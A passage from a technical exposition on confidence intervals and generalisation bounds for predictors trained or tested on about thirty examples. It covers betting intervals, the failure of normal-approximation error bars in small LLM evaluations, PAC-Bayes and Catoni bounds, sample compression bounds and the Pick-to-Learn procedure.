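For two decades nobody could prove that it was valid in general. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) showed that the bound is never looser than several established ones, but proved its coverage only for losses of 0 or 1 and one related case, and relied on simulations for the rest. Nikos Vlassis and Philip Thomas proved it in 2026, for every sample size and every distribution. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, then compared two-sided 95% intervals for marks of 0, ½ and 1, and computed their coverage exactly for 3,321 distributions:

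| Interval | Mean width, n = 10 | Mean width, n = 30 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.47 | 0.27 | 95.4% |
| Betting | 0.59 | 0.32 | 94.6% |
| Hoeffding | 0.73 | 0.47 | 99.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.00 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Student's t | 0.45 | 0.25 | 31.4% |

Student's t, the standard textbook interval, is slightly narrower than Gaffke's but can fail badly. If one mark in eighty differs from the rest, 69% of samples of thirty contain only identical marks. The t interval then has no width at all and misses the true mean. (The betting interval falls just short of 95% in the table because Abraham had to approximate its coverage.)

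Betting intervals come from an imaginary game. To test whether the mean loss could be as high as m, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the losses will be lower. Before each loss X, the gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/(1 − m), which may depend on earlier losses but not on X. The wealth then changes by a factor of

1 + λ(m − X).

If the true mean is m or higher, this factor is at most 1 on average, whatever the strategy. By Markov's inequality, the gambler then has at most a 5% chance of finishing with 20 dollars or more. If the gambler finishes with 20 dollars or more, the user rejects m. The bound is the largest m that the user does not reject.

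In the example with half marks, a gambler who always stakes the maximum multiplies the wealth by 0.5/(1 − m) at each step. After thirty steps, the wealth reaches 20 dollars once m passes 54.8%, which matches Gaffke's bound. For thirty tests without an error, the same strategy gives 9.5%. But a single loss of 1 reduces the wealth to zero, so practical strategies stake less and adjust to the variation in the data. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) developed such strategies. Shekhar and Ramdas proved in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) that the resulting intervals become narrower than empirical Bernstein intervals as the sample grows.

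Much of the later work concerns how to choose the stake. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) observes that a gambler who needs 20 dollars should stop on reaching that amount, and until then should set each stake by how many rounds remain and how far the wealth still has to grow. Applying this rule to the betting version of Hoeffding's inequality can only make the interval narrower. On thirty simulated results of 0 or 1, the method came close to the optimal randomised interval and clearly beat the 2020 method. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) gives stakes for which the interval's width approaches that of the normal approximation as the sample grows. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that Gaffke's interval has this property too.

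One advantage of the betting methods over Gaffke's is that they remain valid when the losses depend on each other, as long as the expected loss is the same at every step whatever came before. This advantage doesn't matter with thirty independent held-out examples, and Gaffke's interval does better at that size in Abraham's comparison.

### Misleading results from small test sets

Many people who test models use none of these bounds and report the observed accuracy, sometimes with error bars from the normal approximation. This approximation relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is nearly normally distributed. With three errors in thirty tests, it gives an upper limit on the error rate of 19.0% instead of 23.9%. A predictor with a true error of 20% makes three errors or fewer 12% of the time, so its limit is too low more than twice as often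 as it should be. With no errors, the approximation gives an upper limit of zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against normal-approximation intervals for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Such tests are common because good questions are expensive. The AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, and LiveBench, whose questions change often, averaged 55 per task. On a 20-question test of tool use, some of the intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated 80,000 small test sets from models of known accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

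As replacements, they recommend Wilson's interval, a corrected version of the normal approximation, and a Bayesian interval that treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand. They prefer both to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they consider too wide. For a certificate, however, the wider interval is safer. Their simulations draw the true accuracy at random, so the coverage they measure is an average over good and bad models. After thirty tests without an error, Wilson's one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is 8.3%. A predictor with a true error of 9% passes all thirty tests 5.9% of the time, so for that predictor the limit fails more often than 5%.

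Thirty questions grouped around five passages of text carry less information than thirty unrelated questions, because a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups kept the right coverage at every size tested. The binomial bound fails for the same reason if several of the thirty held-out messages come from one sender.

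It is hard to tell from a small test set which of two models is better. Suppose model A gets 27 of 30 questions right and model B gets 24. They may differ on only seven questions, with A alone correct on five and B alone correct on two. If the models were equally good, A alone would be correct on at least five of those seven 23% of the time.

Small test sets also distort what people read about models, even if every team tests honestly. Suppose many teams build predictors with a true accuracy of 70%, and only those that score at least 80% attract attention. The share of teams that reach 80% by luck is 24% with 20 test examples, 16% with 30, and less than 2% with 100, so the smaller studies seem to have better predictors.

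### Choosing a model on the test set

A single user can cause the same distortion by testing several models and keeping the best. Suppose ten predictors each have a true error of 30% and make their errors independently. On thirty held-out examples, the best of them makes 5.3 errors on average, an error rate of about 18%. The uncorrected 95% binomial bound is below the true 30% whenever the best predictor makes four errors or fewer, which happens 26% of the time instead of the intended 5% at most.

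Seldin stresses that calling some data a test set does not prevent this. In his example, a user picks the best version of a simple method on validation data, tests it once on a separate test set and is unhappy with the result. The user then repeats the steps with a neural network, which scores better on the same test set, and adopts it. The network's test error underestimates its true error on average, because the user would have kept the first method if the network had scored worse.

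The correction is the union bound from the word-list example, with the K predictors that the user tests in place of the 1,024 lists:

| Predictors tested on the same 30 examples | Bound for a winner with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 22.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.1% |

With ten predictors and a winner that makes three errors, the bound rises from 23.9% to 32.0%. The value in the last row of the table is almost the 28% for the 1,024 word lists, because choosing among a thousand fixed predictors by their test errors is the same as training on the test set.

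Alternatively, the user can choose the winner on one part of the held-out data and test it on the rest. With eighteen held-out examples, picking the best of ten predictors on nine and testing it on the other nine gives an error bound of 28.3% at best. Using all eighteen to both choose and test, with the correction for ten predictors, gives 25.5%. At 95% confidence, the two methods have the same best-case bound at 20 predictors, and with more predictors splitting the data gives the lower one.

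The correction also has to count predictors that the user might have tested but did not. Suppose the user tests one model on thirty examples and builds a second model based on the number of errors. That number can be anything from 0 to 30, so there are up to 31 possible second models, and K is 32 instead of 2. The best-case bound is then 19.4%. If the user looks at which examples the first model got wrong, there are about a billion possible error patterns, and the corrected bound for a second model without errors is 55%.

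## PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds let the user train on all thirty examples and compute the bound from the same thirty, so none have to be held out for testing. They extend the Occam's razor bound, in which the user gives each predictor a weight before seeing the data and gets a tighter bound for predictors with more weight. Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, trace the approach to work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997 and by David McAllester in 1998.

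### A distribution over predictors

The filter described earlier calls a message spam if its score exceeds a threshold, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The Occam's razor bound does not work for this filter because no set of weights that add up to 1 can give every threshold a positive weight.

PAC-Bayes bounds use two probability distributions over predictors. The user fixes the prior P before seeing the data and chooses the posterior Q afterwards. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q can be any distribution and does not have to follow from P by Bayes' rule.

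The bound applies to a randomised predictor, which draws a new predictor from Q for every message it labels. Its true error is the average true error of predictors drawn from Q, and its training error is their average training error.

The bound also depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the posterior,

KL(Q‖P) = the average over Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)),

which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as Q concentrates on predictors to which P gave little weight. If Q is simply the part of P that lies in some set of predictors, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/s), where s is the prior probability of that set.

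For the filter, let the prior be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the posterior be uniform over the thresholds that label all thirty messages correctly. These thresholds lie in the gap between the highest-scoring legitimate message and the lowest-scoring spam message. If the scores are spread evenly and the labels contain no noise, the gap covers 6.5% of the range from 0 to 1 on average, and the KL divergence averages 3.0.

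### The bound and its proof

The most widely used version is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once,

kl(q, p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

where q and p are the training error and true error of the randomised predictor and kl is the binary kl. With no training errors, n = 30, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 3, the true error is at most 24%. For comparison, a threshold drawn at random from the gap has a true error of about 2.2% on average.

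The proof starts from a quantity that measures how misleading the sample is about a predictor h, namely φ(h) = n kl(training error of h, true error of h). The learner may choose Q after seeing the data and could therefore favour exactly the misleading predictors. An inequality called change of measure limits the damage:

average of φ over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^φ over P).

To prove this, we subtract KL(Q‖P) from the left-hand side, which leaves the average over Q of ln(e^φ P/Q). Because the logarithm is concave, this is at most the logarithm of the average over Q of e^φ P/Q. That last average is at most the average of e^φ over P.

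The last term no longer contains Q, so a single statement about the prior covers every posterior. For example, if the misleading predictors have a prior probability of 1%, a learner that concentrates on them has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. Seldin's textbook uses change of measure in place of the union bound.

The average of e^φ over P depends on the sample alone. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ times its own expected value with probability at most δ. Only the expected value is then missing. Because the user fixed the prior before drawing the sample, we can compute it for one predictor at a time. A predictor with true error p makes k errors with the binomial probability, and e^φ is then

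(k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / (p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)).

When we multiply the two, p cancels, and the expected value is

Σ C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), with k running from 0 to n.

Each term is the probability that a predictor with a true error of k/n makes exactly k errors. For n = 30 the 31 terms add up to 7.5, and in general the sum is at most 2√n. Because kl is convex, the kl between the average errors is at most the average of φ/n, and the bound follows.

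### What the logarithm costs

If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is 0, and the thirty examples serve as a test set for a randomised predictor fixed in advance. With no errors, the held-out bound is 9.5%, but the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 16%. The difference comes entirely from the ln(2√n) term, which raises the numerator from 3.0 to 5.4.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger's 2001 bound had n in place of 2√n, which Andreas Maurer introduced in 2004, according to *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023). At thirty examples, Maurer's change lowers the bound from 19.2% to 16.4%. Replacing 2√30, which is about 11, with the exact sum of 7.5 lowers it further to 15.4%.

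The logarithm also makes the PAC-Bayes bound looser than the Occam's razor bound when the posterior is a single predictor. In the example of the 1,024 word lists with equal weights, choosing one list gives a KL divergence of ln 1,024, or about 6.9. If that list fits all thirty messages, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 34% and the Occam's razor bound is 28%.

PAC-Bayes gives a tighter bound when many lists fit. Suppose six of the ten words never appear in the thirty messages, and some combination of the other four fits them all. Adding any combination of the six unused words leaves the training error unchanged, so at least 64 lists fit. A posterior spread evenly over those 64 has a KL divergence of ln 16, or 2.8, and gives a bound of 24%. With equal weights, PAC-Bayes is tighter when more than 2√n lists fit, which means at least eleven for thirty messages.

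### Catoni's bounds

Olivier Catoni's version has no extra logarithm. For any β > 0 that the user fixes in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

p ≤ [1 − exp(−βq − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

The proof has the same steps, but φ is now a function that changes linearly with the training error. The expected value of e^φ is then exactly 1, so its logarithm vanishes. In return, β is a bet on how large the training error will be:

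| Bound at n = 30, δ = 0.05 | No training errors, KL = 0 | No training errors, KL = 3 | 10% training error, KL = 0 | 10% training error, KL = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-kl | 16.4% | 24.4% | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Catoni, β = 2 | 11.0% | 21.0% | 30.0% | 38.1% |
| Catoni, β = 5 | 9.6% | 18.2% | 45.4% | 50.7% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl without ln(2√n), not proved | 9.5% | 18.1% | 28.2% | 37.8% |

A user who cannot guess the training error can compute the bound at both values of β, using δ/2 for each. With a KL divergence of 0, the better of the two bounds is 11.6% for no training errors and 31.9% for a training error of 10%, both still tighter than PAC-Bayes-kl. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) proves a strengthened Catoni bound that holds for all values of the parameter at once.

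For the filter with a threshold, Catoni's bound with β = 5 gives about 18%, since the KL divergence averages 3. The user could instead set the threshold at the middle of the gap in twelve messages and test it on the other eighteen. If the test finds no errors, which happens in about 58% of samples, the binomial bound is 15.3%. Otherwise it is at least 23.8%. Neither approach is clearly better on this simple problem.

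Catoni's bound also gives a training method, which is to choose the posterior that minimises the bound. This is the Gibbs posterior (*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, 2025), which multiplies each predictor's prior weight by e^(−β) for every training error the predictor makes. With β = 2, each error divides the weight by 7.4.

Penalising errors too heavily can be harmful when labels are noisy. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) studies a similar rule that trades training error against λ times the KL divergence. With λ = 1, the rule corresponds to a form of Bayesian inference. If some posterior close to the prior has a true error of 10%, the rule's error can still approach 27.8% in the worst case, however much data it gets. To reach 10%, λ has to grow with the sample size n, and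 the best rate comes from a λ of order √n, up to a logarithmic factor.

### How tight the proof can get

Both versions are special cases of one theorem, which allows any convex function Δ(q, p) as the measure of distance between training error and true error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

Δ(q, p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln I)/n,

where I is the expected value of e^(nΔ) for the least favourable true error. Foong and colleagues asked which Δ gives the tightest bound at small sample sizes. They proved that for every convex Δ,

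Δ(q, p) ≤ kl(q, p) + (ln I)/n.

So the general theorem cannot rule out any true error p that satisfies kl(q, p) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n, because such a p also satisfies the theorem's condition. No choice of Δ can therefore give a tighter bound than the last row of the table, which is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without its ln(2√n) term.

When the KL divergence is 0, that limit is the Chernoff bound for held-out examples, which is looser than the binomial bound whenever there are errors on those examples. No refinement of Δ can remove this difference, so matching the binomial bound would require a different proof.

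It is not clear that the limit can be reached. For any given sample, the best β in Catoni's bound gives exactly the limit, but the guarantee doesn't hold if β is chosen after seeing the data. To find out how close a valid bound could come, Foong and colleagues used a small neural network to represent Δ and trained it to minimise the bound at n = 30 and δ = 0.1. When the training error and KL divergence were the same for every sample, the network converged to the best Catoni bound, as the theorem predicts. When they varied from sample to sample, the average bound came close to the limit. In one of these cases, the training error was either 30% with a KL divergence of 1 or 40% with a KL divergence of 50. The network's bound was tighter there than PAC-Bayes-kl, which was tighter than any single Catoni bound.

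Foong and colleagues left two open problems:

1. Is there always a Δ, fixed before seeing the data, whose average bound reaches the limit? If so, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound would be valid without ln(2√n), which Langford had conjectured in 2002.
2. Is there a PAC-Bayes bound that becomes the binomial bound when the posterior equals the prior?

Hellström and Guedj still described the shortened bound as unproven, and in 2025 Guan and colleagues called it an open question whether PAC-Bayes can match the Occam's razor bound. Hellström and Guedj did show that the logarithm isn't needed when the guarantee is for errors averaged over samples. The kl between the average training error and the average true error is then at most the average KL divergence divided by n. With no training errors and an average KL divergence of 3, the average true error is at most 9.5%. The proof works because the averages are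 fixed numbers, so the best β doesn't depend on the sample.

Guan and colleagues removed the logarithm from a high-probability bound, but only in a case where an older bound already lacked it. They bound the probability of a misleading sample with the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same operation to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. For a finite class with equal weights, the best version of their bound is the Occam's razor bound. With unequal weights, it uses the smallest weight for every predictor, so in the earlier example, the bound for the favoured word list with half the weight is 29.8% instead of 11.6%. Their experiment used fifty linear classifiers with equal weights and 100 to 1,600 examples. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) proves that this method gives the best possible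 inequalities of its kind.

Another option is to replace the KL divergence. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) shows that a different divergence can give strictly better bounds, so KL is not the best measure of how far training moves the posterior from the prior. However, its bound on the gap between training error and true error contains the term (2 + √ln(2√n/δ))/√n. With thirty examples and δ = 0.05, this term is 79 percentage points, even if the posterior equals the prior.

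*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) makes the bound easier to compute, with new formulas that approximate the solution of the kl inequality more closely than earlier ones. With thirty examples, bisection finds the exact solution almost instantly, so an approximation can't improve on it.

### An experiment with thirty and sixty examples

The calculations so far compare formulas, but in practice a user chooses between two procedures. The better choice depends on how much a predictor gains from training on the examples that a test would set aside. Foong and colleagues designed an experiment to give both procedures as much advantage as possible.

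Each task was to classify points on a line into two classes, according to whether a random smooth curve drawn for that task was above or below a certain level at each point. The learner saw 30 or 60 labelled points, and all bounds had a failure probability of δ = 0.1.

The learners were neural networks that read a whole dataset and returned a normal distribution over the weights of a linear classifier. Foong and colleagues trained a separate network on 80,000 tasks to minimise each type of PAC-Bayes bound. This training also tuned the prior, the classifier's features and, where the bound had one, the parameter β or the function Δ. For the held-out tests, they trained a network to minimise the error on the held-out points. They then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new tasks. The bounds are valid for these tasks because the tuning never used their data.

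They also varied the share of each dataset used for the prior, or for training in the held-out tests, from 0 to 80%. Strictly, choosing the best share afterwards requires a correction, which they left out for all methods.

The binomial test bound, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing, was the tightest. The Catoni bound and the bound with a learned Δ, both using 40% of the examples to learn the prior, were slightly tighter than the best Chernoff test bound. PAC-Bayes-kl was the loosest. The Catoni bound, the learned Δ and the unproven limit gave almost the same values, so a better Δ would barely have tightened the bound on these tasks.

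The theorem about the limit helps explain why the binomial test bound was tighter. With twelve training examples, eighteen test examples and one test error, the binomial bound at δ = 0.1 is 19.9% and the Chernoff bound is 24.4%. A PAC-Bayes bound has to make up this difference through better training, because when its posterior equals its prior, it is at best as tight as the Chernoff bound.

PAC-Bayes did produce better predictors. At the 40% split, the predictor certified by the held-out binomial test had about twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes predictor, which learned from all the examples. The binomial test therefore gives a tighter certificate for a worse predictor. It is the better choice for proving that the error is below some limit, but a user who needs accurate predictions and only wants some guarantee may prefer PAC-Bayes.

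The experiment was limited to one-dimensional tasks with normally distributed priors and posteriors. Few users have 80,000 similar tasks for tuning. Langford had already found in 2005 that test bounds were tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds on real datasets with about 145 examples.

### Priors that learn from part of the data

The prior must not depend on the examples that the bound uses, but it may depend on others. The user can therefore build the prior from twelve of the thirty examples and compute the bound on the other eighteen. The posterior may still depend on all thirty, so the eighteen also improve the predictor, unlike examples in a held-out test. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to a 2006 paper by Ambroladze and colleagues.

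A prior learned from twelve of the 30 examples is closer to the final posterior, which lowers the KL divergence, but the bound then divides by 18 instead of 30. For the filter with a threshold, the KL divergence falls from 3.0 to 0.9 on average, yet the PAC-Bayes-kl bound rises from 24% to 28%. The split can help on harder problems. If both KL divergences were four times as large, it would lower the bound from 44% to 38%.

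With no training errors, this split cannot help if the KL divergence under the original prior is below about 3.2, because even a prior equal to the posterior gives a bound of 24.8% with eighteen examples. Foong and colleagues got their best results by using 40% of the data to learn the prior because their tasks were hard enough for this to help.

### Bounding a difference between predictors

A prior built from some of the data usually comes with a good predictor, such as the best one for those twelve examples. If the final predictor agrees with this reference on most inputs, it may be easier to bound the difference between their errors. The true error of the final predictor is then

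(its true error − the reference's true error) + the reference's true error.

The user can bound the last term with a binomial test, since the reference does not depend on the remaining examples. The difference in brackets, called the excess loss, is 1 on a single example if only the final predictor is wrong, −1 if only the reference is wrong, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

The binary kl bound requires losses between 0 and 1. Rescaling the excess loss to that range maps 0 to one half, so the bound is as loose for two classifiers that always agree as it is for fair coin tosses. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) solves this by separating the errors a classifier adds relative to the reference from those it avoids. It computes an upper bound on the first and a lower bound on the second, each with failure probability δ/2, and subtracts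 the second from the first.

Suppose 1,000 examples played no part in choosing the prior or the reference. The reference and the final predictor are each wrong on 20% of them, the two disagree on 2%, and the KL divergence is 20. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound on the final predictor's error is 30.3%. If each part of the excess-loss bound gets half of δ, the excess loss over the reference is at most 5.4% and the reference's error is at most 22.6%, so the final predictor's error is at most 28.0%.

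With few examples, adding two bounds gives a looser result than using one. If neither predictor makes any errors on eighteen examples and the KL divergence is 0, the bound on the excess loss is 30.4% and the bound on the reference's error is 18.5%. Their total is 48.9%, compared with 24.8% without the decomposition.

Recursive PAC-Bayes, which Yi-Shan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, repeats the decomposition over several portions of the data. As Tasdighi and colleagues explain it, each portion produces a new posterior, which serves as the prior for the next portion. The bound after step t is

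B(t) = (bound on the excess loss at step t) + κ B(t − 1),

where κ is a factor below 1 and the excess loss compares the new posterior with κ times the error of the previous one. With κ = ½, each step halves the contribution of all earlier ones, and information from the earlier portions is not lost. Tasdighi and colleagues applied this to programs that control simulated robots and found that the certificates became much tighter with more steps.

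However, for thirty examples split into twelve and eighteen, the bound on the excess loss at the second step alone is again 30.4% at best, before adding anything for the first step. The recursion also divides δ among its steps, so more steps make this worse.

### Betting inside PAC-Bayes

Refinements that don't split the data fare better at small sizes. Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, replaced the function kl with the wealth of the gambler from the previous section, who bets that the losses will be lower than a supposed mean. For each predictor, they take the logarithm of the wealth that the best fixed stake would have reached in hindsight. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior and every sample size at once, the average of this logarithm over Q is at most

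KL(Q‖P) + ln(√π Γ(n + 1)/Γ(n + ½)) + ln(1/δ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The second term is the price of hindsight, because no gambler can know the best stake in advance. At n = 30 it is ln 9.7, slightly less than ln(2√n), which is ln 11.

The betting bound improves most on the PAC-Bayes-kl bound when losses take intermediate values between 0 and 1. If every predictor in the posterior has a loss of exactly 0.5 on each of thirty summaries and the KL divergence is 3, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 83% and the betting bound is 62%. The betting bound is lower because it can use the fact that the losses do not vary.

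For errors that are either 0 or 1, the logarithm of the wealth is φ, and the gain comes from the last step of the proof. Jang and colleagues numerically find the largest average true error that satisfies the inequality, rather than first replacing the average of the kl terms with the kl between the averages. Suppose half of the posterior is on a predictor with no training errors and the other half is on one that gets 20% of the training examples wrong. With a KL divergence of 0, their method lowers the bound from 36% to 32%. If no predictor makes any training errors, it lowers the bound from 16.4% to 16.1%.

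In simulations by Jang and colleagues, with sample sizes from 2 to about 33,000, the intervals were consistently tighter than those of the older PAC-Bayes bounds. Since the guarantee covers all sample sizes at once, a user who finds the bound for thirty examples too loose can label twenty more and compute it again without any correction. But unlike Catoni's bound, this one has no simple formula for the best posterior, and Jang and colleagues tested only priors and posteriors that they had fixed in advance.

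### From a randomised predictor to a single one

Most users want a predictor that always gives the same message the same label, but PAC-Bayes bounds don't cover such predictors directly. In an infinite class such as the thresholds, a posterior with all its weight on one predictor has an infinite KL divergence from a smooth prior. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a deterministic learner for which the ordinary bound is infinite whatever the prior. The paper obtains useful bounds for that learner by measuring how much its output depends on blocks of the data, but these bounds hold on average over training samples and don't certify the predictor learned from a particular sample.

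The simplest fix is a majority vote, weighted by the posterior Q. If the vote mislabels a message, predictors with at least half of the posterior weight mislabel it too, so the randomised predictor is wrong on that message at least half the time. The vote's true error is therefore at most twice that of the randomised predictor. For the filter, this raises the bound from 24.4% to 48.8%, which is barely better than a coin toss. The factor of 2 is usually larger than necessary, because a vote tends to cancel errors that its members don't share. The vote's error is also at most four times the probability that two predictors drawn independently from Q are both wrong. This second limit is lower than the first if the predictors' errors differ enough, but the user then has to bound the joint errors as well.

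Alternatively, the user can draw one predictor from the posterior and keep it. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) presents a bound for this case, called a disintegrated bound, by Omar Rivasplata and colleagues. This bound replaces the KL divergence, which is an average over Q, with ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the drawn predictor h. The proof is even shorter than before, because the average over Q of e^φ P/Q is at most the average of e^φ over P, and the bound then follows from Markov's inequality.

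For the filter, every threshold in the gap has the same ratio Q(h)/P(h), so the bound for a single threshold is the same as for the randomised predictor, which is 24% if the KL divergence is 3. But the 95% confidence now covers both the draw of the sample and the draw of the threshold. The user also has to fix the method for turning data into a posterior before seeing the data, and may draw only one threshold, because drawing until one looks good would break the guarantee.

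A third approach uses the posterior mean, which for the filter is the middle of the gap. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) adds to the bound a penalty that exactly covers the difference between the randomised predictor and the predictor at the mean. The penalty depends on how sharply the loss changes with the predictor's parameters. The result depends on a PAC-Bayes bound for losses without an upper limit, which Pierre Alquier and colleagues published in 2016.

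## Sample compression bounds

Sample compression bounds, like PAC-Bayes bounds, need no held-out examples, but they don't require a prior. They apply when a few of the training examples are enough to rebuild the trained predictor. The remaining examples then work almost like a test set, but the bound has to allow for their role in determining which few were selected. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986.

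The support vector machine is the best-known example. Given points of two classes in the plane, it finds the separating line with the widest empty strip around it. Only the points on the edges of the strip, the support vectors, determine the line, so deleting any other point and training again gives the same line. In the plane, three support vectors are enough to determine it, so the whole predictor can be reconstructed from those three labelled points.

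### The price of choosing three examples

Suppose the user had decided in advance to train on messages 4, 11 and 19. The other 27 would be ordinary held-out examples, and a predictor with a true error above ε would label them all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^27. But the user learns which three messages matter only after seeing all thirty. There are 4,060 ways to choose three messages from thirty, and the union bound over these choices gives

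4,060 (1 − ε)^27 ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms, ln 4,060 + ln 20 is 11.3, and dividing by 27 gives 0.419. The bound on the true error is 1 − e^(−0.419), or about 34%. For general n and k it is

ε = 1 − (δ/C(n, k))^(1/(n−k)).

A support vector machine that separates thirty points in the plane therefore has a true error of at most 34%, with 95% confidence. The same bound holds if it needs only two support vectors, because adding any third point to them doesn't change the line. The classical bound for lines was 114%, or 36% after we removed the rounding from its proof.

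The formula contains neither the number of dimensions nor the VC dimension, so it can give a usable bound for texts represented by 768 numbers, where the classical bound cannot. For example, a rule might compare one of the 768 numbers with a threshold. The colleague can rebuild it from one training example, whose value sets the threshold, and a short message specifying which number to compare and which side of the threshold is spam. There are 30 × 1,536 possible combinations of example and message. If the rule labels the other 29 texts correctly, the bound on its error rate is 38%.

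Mistakes on the unused examples raise the bound. With 27 unused examples and δ/4,060 in place of δ, the binomial tail bound gives an error rate of at most 41% for one mistake and 52% for three.

### When the data decide how many examples to keep

In higher dimensions, the number of support vectors is not known in advance. The bound must then hold for every possible size k at once, which means dividing δ among the sizes, as in the weighted finite-class bound. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2025) uses a common choice that gives size k a share of 6/(π²(k + 1)²), so size 0 gets 61% of δ and size 3 gets 3.8%. For three kept examples, this raises the bound from 34% to 42%.

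Support vector machines more than recover this loss because they are stable compression methods, meaning that removing unused examples never changes which examples they keep. The union bound does not use this property and treats the 4,060 choices as unrelated.

Stability tightens this bound. If the user picks ten of the thirty points at random, the probability that all three support vectors are among them is 120/4,060, or about 3%. When they are, training on those ten alone would have produced the same line, so the other twenty points are held-out test data, and the line classifies all of them correctly. A line with a true error above ε does so with probability at most (1 − ε)^20. The probability of getting such a line from all thirty points, multiplied by 3%, is therefore at most (1 − ε)^20. Dividing by 3% gives a factor of about 34, in place of 4,060. There are seven fewer test points,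 but the bound on the error still falls from 34% to 28%.

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give a short proof of a sharper version, which Marco Campi and Simone Garatti first proved in 2023. It combines random subsets of all sizes and lets the data decide k. If X is the number of errors in n tests of a predictor with true error ε, the bound is the ε that solves

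ε · P(X = k) / P(X > k) = δ/n.

Repeated halving finds the solution. For thirty examples and no errors on the unused ones, the three bounds compare as follows:

| Examples kept | k fixed in advance | k decided by the data | Stable method, k decided by the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 27.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 41.7% | 31.0% |
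| 5 | 44.8% | 53.1% | 40.0% |
| 7 | 53.3% | 61.9% | 48.1% |

With two or more kept examples, the stable bound is the lowest, even though it doesn't require the user to fix k. It passes 50% at eight kept examples. Paccagnan and Tirlea show that it cannot be improved if stability is the only assumption. They construct a stable method for which the bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ, so one of the bound's values could be lowered only by raising another.

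At this sample size, solving the equation numerically gives a much tighter bound than the explicit formula quoted in *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026). The formula is never below the numerical solution, and for k = 3 and n = 30 it gives 112% instead of 31%. The paper's own theorem shows that a bound of k/n plus a margin of order 1/√n is possible, without the logarithm in the older margin. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so it can't be used to calculate a bound for thirty examples.

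The bound also helps distinguish learning from memorising. In the earlier example where coin tosses decide the labels, the true error is 50%, so a valid bound can be 48% or lower on at most one sample in twenty. On the other samples, a stable method that fits the labels must keep more than seven of the thirty examples. If the method needs to keep only three, that is evidence of a real pattern, however many weights the predictor has.

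The same theory applies when the predictor makes training errors. The bound is then the one for the number of kept examples plus the number of unused examples that the predictor gets wrong. With three kept examples and three mistakes, k = 6 and the bound is 44%, compared with 52% from the union bound with k fixed at 3.

For a support vector machine, even the stable bound is often too high, because it limits the probability that a new example would change the set of kept examples. A new point that falls inside the empty strip on the correct side of the line changes the support vectors, even though the line had labelled it correctly.

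### Pick-to-Learn

Most learning methods, including the usual ways of training neural networks, do not compress their data. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, found a way to turn any training method into a stable compressing one. The procedure wraps a loop around the method:

1. Start with an initial predictor and an empty training list.
2. Test the current predictor on every example that is not on the list.
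3. If it labels all of them correctly, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the example it handles worst, retrain on the list, and return to step 2.

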